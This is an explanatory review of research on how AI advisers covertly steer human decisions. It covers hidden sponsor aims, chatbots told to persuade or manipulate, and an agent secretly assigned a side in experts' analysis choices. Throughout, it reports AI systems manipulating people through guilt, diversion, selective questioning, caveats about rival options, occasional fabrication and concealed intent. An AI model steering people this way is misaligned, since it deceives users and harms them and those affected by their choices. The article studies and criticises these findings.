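# Covert and transparent influence of AI advice on human decisions

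## What makes AI advice covert or transparent?

AI systems now advise people on purchases, investments, medical treatment and political questions. Some are chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, while others rank options on a screen or flag a risk to an official who then decides. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. Such advice is transparent when the recipient can know its source, aim, sponsor, grounds and reliability. Influence is covert when the recipient does not know that they are being steered, who or what is steering them, towards what end, or by what means. Much advice is transparent in some of these respects and covert in others.

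### The three parties

Suppose a woman has $1,000 to save for her son's training, and she asks her bank's chatbot to help her choose between two funds, a steady one and a riskier one that may grow faster. The chatbot is the adviser. The woman is the decider because she receives the advice and makes the choice. Her son, who lives with the result but may never see the conversation, is an affected person.

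The roles of advisor and decider come from psychology. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers applied an older "judge-advisor" framework to AI, with the machine as advisor and the human as judge. Those two roles leave out the person affected by the decision, who often has the most at stake. A loan applicant, for instance, depends on a bank officer who reads the file alongside a machine's risk score.

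The savings case is close to a real experiment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), had participants divide a hypothetical $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one, talk with a model that had a covert goal of moving money towards one of them, and then divide it again. Some participants talked with a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, and others with a version that had the same covert goal but was instructed not to deceive. The researchers could vary the technique while holding the hidden aim constant only because the two are separate.

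### What an adviser can hide

In the bank's chat, six things may be out of the woman's sight:

- **That any steering occurs.** She takes the conversation for a neutral comparison.
- **That the source is an AI.** The messages carry the signature "Anna, savings team".
- **The aim or the sponsor.** The bank earns a higher fee on the risky fund and has told the chatbot to promote it. This is a hidden objective. An adviser can also acquire one in training, without anybody writing it down.
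- **The technique.** The chatbot describes the risky fund warmly and at length, and gives the steady fund one flat sentence.
- **The options left out.** A competitor sells a third fund that costs less than either.
- **The error rate.** The chatbot gets fees wrong in one answer out of twenty, and nothing on the screen says so.

A chatbot can be open about being an AI, and even about its sponsor, without revealing that it has been instructed to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Afterwards, 98 to 99 percent of each group said they had talked with an AI, even in the group that saw no label. The researchers also partly disclosed the sponsor by introducing the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Two of the three groups did not see the chatbot's instruction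 to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. The third group read the instruction, and their attitudes shifted about half as much as those of the other groups.

A chatbot can disclose that it is promoting a product without disclosing how. In one condition of a book-shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeled those books "Sponsored". But they did not label the caveats the chatbot added to the other books or its perfunctory descriptions of them.

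An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a shopping assistant that asks about an attribute on which the promoted product excels. The customer answers truthfully and the recommender follows her answers faithfully, but she misses a product she would have preferred because the assistant never asked about something she cared about more. In the savings chat, the assistant would ask "How much growth are you hoping for?" but never "When will you need the money?" The paper tested the idea on synthetic shoppers, so it is evidence that such a channel can exist but weak evidence of how much real customers lose.

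AI advice can leave out options or have unknown error rates without anyone having planned it. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and collected 2,208 answers from four AI assistants to requests for a place to go. A company with a commercial interest in the subject funded and ran the study. The assistants never recommended 85.6 percent of the venues. A venue was more likely to appear in an answer if it had more reviews, its own website and listed prices, while its star rating made no clear difference at that stage. The assistants also recommended permanently closed venues 93 times. A tourist who reads a short list of names can see none of this, and the owners of the missing venues, who are also affected persons, can see even less. An invisible omission is covert influence only when some aim explains it, whether an operator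 supplied that aim or the system picked it up in training.

The word "hidden" is ambiguous. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what must go unseen for an influence to count as hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the influence came about. On the last reading, any unlabeled AI-written message would count as hidden influence, even a dull and accurate one. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which offers a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, treats hiddenness as a matter of degree.

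Transparency also depends on how specific a disclosure is and when it comes. *The Transparency of Nudging* (Pajmon and Strle, 2024) uses the philosopher Luc Bovens's distinction between openness about a general technique and openness about each use of it. The bank's terms of service might say that its assistant "may highlight partner products", which discloses the technique but leaves the woman unaware that the ranking in front of her reflects a fee. Bovens doubted that general openness was enough, but he also thought a notice at every instance might be too much to ask, since any list has to put something first. Pajmon and Strle also distinguish influence that people can recognise before they choose from influence they recognise only afterwards. If the fee first appears in the contract summary after the woman has signed, the information is accurate but too late to help her choose.

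### Five kinds of influence

Researchers define the main kinds of influence in rival ways, but a working version of each is enough to follow the evidence.

Informing means supplying facts that bear on a choice without aiming at any one option, such as the fact that the steady fund charges 0.2 percent a year and the risky one 0.9. Persuading means offering arguments or framings that the other person takes into her own reasoning, so that she comes to prefer a particular option. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents influence each other, defines persuasion similarly. The chatbot persuades when it says that she can wait out a bad year because she won't touch the money for ten years.

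A nudge predictably alters people's choices by changing how options appear, without forbidding any of the options. Pajmon and Strle trace this definition to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book popularized the term. For example, a chatbot that lists a risky fund first, with its box already ticked, nudges the user toward that fund.

To deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose. *Inter-Agent Influence* defines deception more narrowly, as introducing false inputs, but a true statement can also deceive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a shop's chatbot which of three vacuum cleaners have a fine-particle filter. Before a round of training on human feedback, the model replied that options A and C did. After the training, it replied that option B was the cheapest one that "may meet your requirement". The paper classifies this reply as a true statement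 with a crucial omission. A customer could easily conclude from it that B has the filter.

Manipulating someone means influencing them by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to guilt and false urgency among the signs. The chatbot appeals to guilt when it says that a mother who thought ahead would not settle for the steady fund. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, include secrecy in their definition of AI manipulation, though philosophers dispute whether manipulation must be hidden.

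Papers define persuasion, manipulation and deception differently. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a subset of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation, so their figures for "persuasive efficacy" include people the model won over by both fair and unfair means. The kind of influence also doesn't determine whether it is covert. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued from facts and evidence, which are ordinary means of persuasion, to advance a goal it had been told to conceal.

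### How researchers measure influence and detection

The simplest measure is the share of people who choose the promoted option, compared with a baseline. Salvi and colleagues randomly promoted one book in five, so people picking blindly would choose a promoted book 20 percent of the time. They also tested an ordinary search page with the promoted books at the top, where people chose one 22.4 percent of the time. Akbulut and colleagues used a stricter baseline, a group that read one-sided cards, so the difference between the groups shows what a conversation adds to slanted text. A comparison with neutral text would also include the effect of the slant and would probably show a larger difference.

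Another approach is to record a first choice, show the advice, and record the choice again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two ratios:

Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

Switch fraction = decisions that the person changed to match the advice ÷ decisions where the person first disagreed with it

A study that shows the advice from the start cannot yield a switch fraction, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out in its review of such measures. For some of its data, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead compares people who got advice with a separate group who got none, and infers from the difference how far the advice moved people. Switching can be measured without knowing the right answer, which is an advantage for choices like the woman's. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) relies on this in an experiment about approving a budget.

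When a decision involves an amount, researchers often measure influence with the weight of advice, which is the person's shift toward the advice divided by the gap between their initial choice and the advice. Suppose the woman first puts 30 percent in the risky fund, the chatbot argues for 80 percent, and she settles on 50 percent. She has moved 20 of a possible 50 percentage points, so the weight of advice is 0.4.

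In a hypothetical study, two groups of 100 savers write down their initial choice of fund. One group then talks with a chatbot that promotes the risky fund, while the other reads a neutral leaflet. Everyone chooses again and says whether they noticed any attempt to steer them.

| | Chatbot | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: steady fund | 60 | 60 |
| First choice: risky fund | 40 | 40 |
| Switched from steady to risky | 24 | 9 |
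| Switched from risky to steady | 4 | 4 |
| Final choice: risky fund | 60 | 45 |
| Reported steering | 20 | 8 |
| Reported steering and named the risky fund | 15 | 4 |

The agreement fraction in the chatbot group is 60 percent, but this overstates the chatbot's influence because 36 of those 60 savers wanted the risky fund from the start and stayed with it. Compared with the leaflet, the chatbot raised the share choosing the risky fund by 15 points, from 45 to 60 percent. The switch fraction counts only savers who initially disagreed with the advice. In the chatbot group, 24 of these 60 savers switched (40 percent), compared with 9 of 60 in the leaflet group (15 percent). The chatbot's effect on this measure is 25 points, which is larger because the measure leaves out everyone who agreed at the outset. Both figures are correct. The chatbot did not cause all 24 switches, since about nine would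 have happened anyway, though nobody can tell which nine.

Detection is whether people notice that they are being steered and can say what they are being steered towards. Salvi and colleagues measured it by asking participants whether they had perceived any bias, then asking those who said yes to name the promoted products. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. With this kind of scoring, detection in the invented case is 15 percent.

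Asking people to name the promoted products helps avoid counting a lucky guess as detection. Among Salvi and colleagues' search-page users who claimed to see bias, only 24.4 percent of the products they named were promoted, hardly better than chance. Memory is also unreliable. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 29.5 percent of the unlabelled group recalled seeing an AI label. A low detection score doesn't necessarily mean that people were unaware, either. Even the shoppers who had a warning and visible "Sponsored" labels scored only 35.1 percent, perhaps because some of them saw the labels but didn't think of sponsorship as bias. I would treat a detection score as a rough sign of awareness, best compared with the score of a group that nobody tried to steer.

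### Advice that people can work with and challenge

A woman who knew all six things about her bank's chatbot would still get its advice as a block of prose that she could only accept or reject. Four other properties affect what she, or her son, can do about that advice.

Structured advice sets out separate claims with the reasons for and against each. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, favour a form that presents competing hypotheses with the evidence on both sides and gives no single recommendation. This helps the person deciding, who can see, for example, that the case for a risky fund rests mostly on a ten-year investment horizon.

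Revisable advice changes in a traceable way when the decider corrects a premise. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) sketches how this could work in medicine. A language model proposes arguments, such as that the symptoms match a condition and that a drug treats it well, and links each argument to its source text. A separate program applies fixed rules to determine which arguments stand. When the physician adds that this patient has a contraindication, the program reapplies the rules, and the conclusion may change to avoiding the drug. An ordinary chatbot will also change its answer when a user objects, but the user can't tell whether the objection affected its reasoning or it merely agreed. Revisability helps the decider first, but it can also help others if the correction lasts. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision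 Support with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a correction that repairs one case from a correction that carries over to later ones.

Advice is accountable when an identifiable person or organisation must answer for it and others can compel them to repair harm. This protects both the person making the decision and the people it affects. Accountability does not depend on what the screen shows. The woman could trace each claim about the risky fund to a document and still find that neither the bank nor the chatbot's maker accepts responsibility if a claim is wrong.

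Advice, or a decision based on it, is contestable if someone can take a challenge to a person or body able to change it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) reports an earlier classification based on what people contest, who contests it and how. It is easy to overlook who does the contesting. Vasileiou and colleagues call their medical system contestable because the physician, who makes the decision, can edit its arguments. Contestability matters at least as much to the person affected, who must first find out that a machine advised on the decision. For example, a bank officer may be able to open every argument behind a risk score, correct one and watch the score change, while the applicant just receives a refusal letter.

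## How far does hidden steering move people's decisions?

In recent experiments, AI advisers with an undisclosed aim moved people's choices by roughly 27 to 36 percentage points compared with a neutral adviser or with chance, and most participants voiced no suspicion. The experiments were small and used invented tasks, so their design matters as much as the size of the effects.

In an early comparison of open and hidden steering, *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, Agudo and Matute (2021) ran four experiments on whether an algorithm could influence whom people would vote for or date. The experiments involved no conversation. According to The New Daily (2021), participants looked at photographs of supposed candidates or possible dates, without profiles, and picked someone. In the explicit versions, the screen might rate one person as 90 percent compatible with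 the participant. In the covert versions, the algorithm promoted someone without a visible recommendation.

Explicit recommendations changed people's choices of political candidates but covert ones did not, while the reverse was true for dating. Agudo and Matute had wondered whether people would reject an algorithm's influence to assert their independence. That might explain the dating result, since someone may accept a tip about an unknown politician but resent a machine picking their dates, though this is only a guess. The results are still a reason not to assume that hidden influence always works better than open influence.

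According to Scimex's *Algorithms may be influencing who you date and who you vote for* (2021), the participants had only faces to judge by, and the politicians were fictitious. A slight influence can change a choice that is close to arbitrary. Someone with preferences and facts who can ask questions might be harder to influence, but a chatbot can also do much more than promote a photograph.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

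In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three chatbots about either money or emotional difficulties. Each person worked through three hypothetical scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the money scenarios, the harmful options were products that did not exist, went beyond what the person needed, or made the buyer dependent on them. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself, and the good one was tackling the problem. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

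The neutral chatbot's only goal was to benefit the participant. The manipulative chatbot had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option and an instruction to influence the participant covertly. A third chatbot also had a hidden incentive, and a set of established psychological tactics such as charm, diversion and guilt.

| | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with added tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
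| **Financial scenarios** | | | |
| Moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional scenarios** | | | |
| Moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the chatbot helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
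| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The preprint's abstract and results section give different figures for the financial scenarios. The table uses those from the results section, but the abstract reports harmful switching at 35.8 percent with the neutral chatbot and 62.3 percent with the manipulative one. The neutral figure matters more because it is the baseline. The hidden aim added 33 percentage points of harmful switching according to the results section and about 27 according to the abstract, a large effect in either case. If the 233 participants were spread evenly over the six groups, each group made about 117 decisions, and the two baseline figures differ by around nine decisions.

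Manipulation doesn't explain all of the 61 percent, since more than a quarter of financial decisions moved to a harmful option even with the neutral chatbot. People advised by a chatbot with a hidden aim also lose the good advice an honest one would have given. Users of the neutral chatbot moved to the best option in almost a third of financial decisions, and such moves nearly disappeared when the chatbot had a hidden aim.

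Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more easily steered on financial decisions than on emotional ones, perhaps because they see a machine as objective about quantities and trust their own intuition about feelings. Across all three chatbots, harmful switches made up 49.4 percent of financial decisions and 32.2 percent of emotional ones, but most of that gap was already there with the neutral chatbot. The hidden aim added 29.5 points in the emotional scenarios, which falls between the two possible figures for the financial scenarios. There is therefore little sign that the hidden aim affected people more in the financial scenarios.

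The researchers also looked for traits that made people easier to steer. Lower self-esteem was associated with harmful financial choices (P = 0.03). So were unemployment and greater trust in AI, but those associations did not reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Because the researchers tested so many traits, one result at 0.03 is weak evidence, and I wouldn't use it to predict which users are vulnerable.

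### Did the psychological tactics matter?

Giving the chatbot tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched. The researchers also measured how much ratings of the secretly promoted options changed compared with the neutral group, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings ordinarily vary). In the financial scenarios, the effect was 0.68 with the added tactics and 0.48 without them. In the emotional scenarios, it was 0.34 with them and 0.56 without. The tactics may have strengthened the chatbot's influence on ratings in financial scenarios and weakened it in emotional ones, or these may be chance differences between small groups.

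Sabour and colleagues infer from the switching result that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm and that manipulation needs no special expertise. This seems right as a practical warning, since a company that wants its chatbot to push a product does not have to hire a psychologist. But the result does not show that technique is irrelevant. The plain manipulative chatbot was also told to influence people covertly, and a language model trained on vast amounts of human writing can flatter someone or change the subject without a list of tactics. The groups were also so small that the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten points.

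When the third chatbot used manipulative tactics, it favoured pleasant ones. In emotional scenarios, nearly 46 percent of its replies used what the researchers call pleasure induction, and about 5 percent used guilt. In financial scenarios, it relied more on diversion, which appeared in 23 percent of replies, and it fabricated information in about 4 percent. This may be why so many participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey would have had little reason to suspect that its assistant was harming customers.

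The tactics drew more suspicion without changing more decisions. In the financial scenarios, 28.9 percent of people who met the tactical chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 percent for the plain version, and they switched no more often. People made these remarks spontaneously, as the researchers hadn't asked about motives. A direct question like the one Salvi and colleagues asked their book shoppers might have produced more reports of bias, including mistaken ones.

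These decisions all involved hypothetical purchases and troubles, which could inflate the effect because accepting a bad recommendation had no real consequences. The results could also understate the effect for some people, because the researchers excluded those whose physical or mental health made them vulnerable to distress. Random assignment of chatbots establishes that the chatbot caused the difference, but not how large the difference would be when people are spending their own money.

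To distinguish the effect of a hidden aim from that of unfair tactics, researchers need to test an adviser that has the aim but must argue fairly. One version of the chatbot in Akbulut and colleagues' savings experiment met this condition. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported an experiment in which every agent had to argue honestly.

### Honest arguments for a side picked by coin flip

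Experts who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). To test this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with telling causes from coincidences, to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts worked with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs code, and at the end had to recommend what the cooperative should do with the advisory program.

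The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the AI agent would argue for, and the agent received this assignment in a hidden instruction. The agent was not allowed to distort the data, and it had to change its view if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts knew that they were working with an AI but not that it had been assigned a side.

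*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the options, and a Ukrainian news report on the study, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, gives the rate of agreement for each.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| Weighting | By each farm's production, or every farm equally | 90% |
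| Comparison method | Adjusting the levels, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | 81% |

(Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed over time with how much the others changed. Adjusting the levels compares the farms' results directly, after correcting for other differences between them.)

On average, the analyst chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express this as a gap of 72 points, the difference between 86 percent choosing an option when the agent favours it and 14 percent choosing it when the agent favours the alternative. Sabour and colleagues instead compared a push in one direction with a neutral adviser, so their result, which is less than half as large, isn't directly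 comparable. Compared with chance, the agent's advantage in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study was 36 points. It should also be easier to talk someone into an option that is as good as the alternative than into one that will harm them.

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77 percent of the decisions, so it usually wasn't overturning an opinion. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal in a discussion to keep later ones close to it. Here the agent's proposal also came with ready-made arguments, and the agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option.

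Some analysts did commit to a choice first, and their cases are a better test of whether the agent could change a mind. They switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent argued against their choice, compared with 6 percent when it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's opposition increased switching by 53 percentage points (p < 0.001).

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up intellectual autonomy. This is a fair objection to reading the 86 percent as a rate of thoughtless obedience. When two options are about equally good, a sensible person might well accept the first decent argument for either. Herdağdelen and colleagues themselves leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But the problem remains for whoever relies on the analysis.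 A client hires an expert partly for her judgment on questions with no single right answer, and in this experiment a coin flip decided most of those questions.

### From the method to the recommendation

A coin flip also decided which final recommendation the agent favoured, but this lean had less effect. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, states that 54 percent of analysts supported extending the program to all farms when the agent favoured this, compared with 36 percent when it favoured the alternative.

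In the main statistical model, which adjusts for some participant characteristics, the effect was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid reports a p-value of 0.037 without those adjustments. Both values come from one-tailed tests, which count only evidence for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double them, and neither would then be below the 0.05 threshold. The agent may well have had a direct effect on the recommendation, but fifty people were too few to settle it. The same is true of a more worrying possibility, that the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate. The researchers estimated that effect at 23 points, with a p-value of 0.110.

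The cooperative had set a threshold of a 3 to 4 percent gain in productivity, so the analysts' recommendation depended largely on whether the estimate cleared it. By the time they reached the recommendation, the earlier choices had already helped to produce that estimate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the program raises yields by 5 percent on enrolled farms, whose owners were keen to join, but would raise them by only 2 percent across the whole membership. An agent that persuades the analyst to look only at enrolled farms can almost guarantee a recommendation to expand without mentioning expansion. Even an analyst who carefully compares the estimate with the threshold will find nothing wrong.

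Steering the analysts' methods seems to have influenced their final recommendations. The sides that the coin had assigned on the methods were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory. Four coin flips have sixteen possible combinations, which leaves about three analysts for each, so the 82 percent needs confirmation in a larger group. The mechanism is still plausible, and it makes the weak direct effect much less reassuring, because someone who checked only whether the agent had pushed the final recommendation would miss any influence through the methods.

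### What the analysts knew about it

None of the analysts suspected that anyone had fixed the agent's position in advance, according to KIberblick. They recalled most of their decisions accurately but lacked a sense of where those decisions had come from. In a later questionnaire, 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and Obozrevatel reports that the agent had swayed these people about as much as those who credited it with the leading role. Analysts who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

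When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's talking points at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Some news reports go too far in describing this as a refusal to admit where the arguments came from. A person asked why she chose a method normally gives her reasons, and may not think to add who first told her about them. The 15 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about what the analysts privately knew, but better evidence that a reader of their work would learn almost nothing about the agent's part in it.

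This matters most for the people the decision affects. In a real cooperative, the farmers would receive a recommendation with an expert's name on it and take the name as proof that someone had exercised independent judgment. They could check every calculation and find no error. Turner also concludes that researchers can't fully measure how much AI influenced people by asking them how much they relied on it.

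The influence was covert in a narrower way than in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. The analysts could read every argument and knew that it came from an AI. The agent told no lies and had no harmful product to sell. But the analysts couldn't see that the agent had a side before it looked at the data, or that another analyst might be hearing the opposite case argued just as strongly.

### Would the effect survive outside the experiment?

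The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their influence, so the effect could be weaker in ordinary work. They also used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. A veteran agricultural economist would probably have firmer views about how to measure a harvest, although the 60 percent switching rate suggests that having a view protects people only partly. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, which makes it harder to pick favourable results, but they did so after the first 17 participants had started. The company was also studying its own product. That conflict of interest is less troubling because the result hardly flatters the company, but an independent repeat would still be valuable.

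An agent can favor some options even without a hidden instruction. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. We can't tell from this how hard it would argue for them with a human analyst. In the experiment, a coin toss decided the agent's lean, so different analysts were steered in different directions. But if many research teams used the same model with its usual preferences, their analyses would tend to lean the same way, and a reader might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

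It is also hard to say whether the analysts would have been better off without an agent. Another 11 people chose to work without one. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who had an agent. This doesn't show that avoiding errors makes up for an agent's hidden lean, because the people who chose to work alone had less experience on average, which may explain the difference. Only randomly assigning people to work with or without an agent could settle the question.

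Experiments like these are often criticised for lacking real stakes, and some evidence on this comes from a different kind of task. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants. People answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know, while an AI offered suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When people saw the suggestions, far fewer admitted ignorance, accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and confidence nearly doubled. The effect weakened only slightly when the researchers paid people for correct answers and penalised them for wrong ones. Its size may not carry over to the analysts' choices, because these questions had right answers and those choices did not.

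## What happens when a sponsor stands behind the advice?

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave the adviser a reason to take sides. Companies already have one, because sellers will pay for recommendations. Search engines have long sold advertisements beside their results. These have their own slot, so readers can scroll past them or block them with software, although Salvi and colleagues note that many people fail to recognise them. A conversation may have no separate slot. The same model answers the question, picks the products and describes them, so a sponsor's money could affect any sentence, including one about a competitor.

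A paid mention can also look exactly like an unpaid one. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) worked product mentions into a chatbot's replies. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. The guess was reasonable, because language models do tend to repeat names that are common in their training text. The participant could not have told from the reply's wording whether a sponsor was involved.

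### Choosing a book

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States and asked each to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. The participants expected to receive the book they chose, but the researchers later found that they couldn't send the books and paid out the retail price instead. One group used a search page. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. In every group, a random fifth of the books counted as sponsored.

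| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

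Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points, and the effect was similar for all five models. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models' persuasiveness matters more than the conversational format. They didn't test a search page with equally slanted descriptions, though, so some of those 34 points may come from persuasive text that would also work without a conversation.

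With the plain instruction to persuade, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing other books. They also linked sponsored books to the shopper's tastes 65 points more often and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They attached caveats to the other books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones. The models rarely made outright false claims.

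Shoppers were most likely to end up with a sponsored book when the model had added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. These tactics predicted the outcome better than anything the model wrote in a sponsored book's favour. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation and some shoppers may have been easier to steer from the start. But it suggests that shoppers who watch for a hard sell may overlook what the model writes about the other books, since a dull description of a good book is harder to spot than exaggerated praise.

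### The price of concealment

The shoppers who talked to the plain persuasive chatbot did not know its aim either, so its influence was already covert. Also telling the model to hide its intent made it tone down its pitch. It still tailored the pitch to the shopper's tastes more often for sponsored books than for other books, but that gap fell from 65 to 33 points, and the gap in how often it described books flatly fell from 42 to 8. These and other measured differences in tactics and wording account for over 90 percent of the fall in persuasion from 61.2 to 40.7 percent.

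A seller therefore faces a trade-off between sales and detection. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one won over about 34 more shoppers in every hundred, and the one that concealed its intent about 14 more. Concealment removed three-fifths of the gain but roughly halved the detection score. A seller who cares only about today's sales would do better without it, since just 22.3 percent of shoppers reported any bias even when the model made no effort to hide it. A company with a reputation to protect might accept the lower sales, especially as only 14.6 percent reported bias when the model concealed its intent.

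Persuasion was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). Salvi and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect effects of about ten points, and they recruited the unlabelled group in January 2026 and the labelled group in February, so a small protective effect remains possible. Even with the labels, choices stayed well above the neutral chatbot's 26.8 percent. In some conversations, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

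### The book or a dollar

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of real conviction, because people who had merely given in to the chatbot should have readily taken the money.

The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Around two-thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to the book, so most of them can't have wanted it much, however they came to choose it. The comparison also averages over everyone in a group. Relative to the search page, the persuasive chatbot changed the choices of about 39% of shoppers. If those shoppers had been ten percentage points less likely to keep their books, the group's overall rate would have dropped by only four points, too little to detect reliably with about 400 people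 per group.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let people decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop could be due to chance. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that most people stood by their choice.

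The fall was just as large among shoppers who had seen a warning and labels all along. Perhaps they learned only from the full explanation that the chatbot had been arguing for the sponsored books, not just listing them. But the explanation also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, and some people may have been reacting to that.

Choosing a book has no objectively right answer, and a reader steered to one novel may enjoy it as much as another. A real advertiser would also try to match its product to the customer, which could make the steering more effective and, in some cases, less harmful.

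### When one option is plainly worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a choice that had a wrong answer. Each investor first decided how much of 100 units of play money, convertible to pounds, to put into an index fund in each of six periods. The investor then saw two providers whose funds followed the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9 percent of the fund at the end, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3 percent.

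Final value = (amount per period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

An investor who puts in 45 units per period gets 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 units from A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 from B, each multiplied by market growth. At 100 units, the figures are 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B. A is better up to 66 units and B from 67. Because market growth multiplies both results equally, which fund is better doesn't depend on the market or on the investor's appetite for risk.

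Of the people who got no advice, 63.7 percent picked the better fund. Those who got advice talked with an adviser randomly assigned to promote one of the two funds.

| Adviser | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
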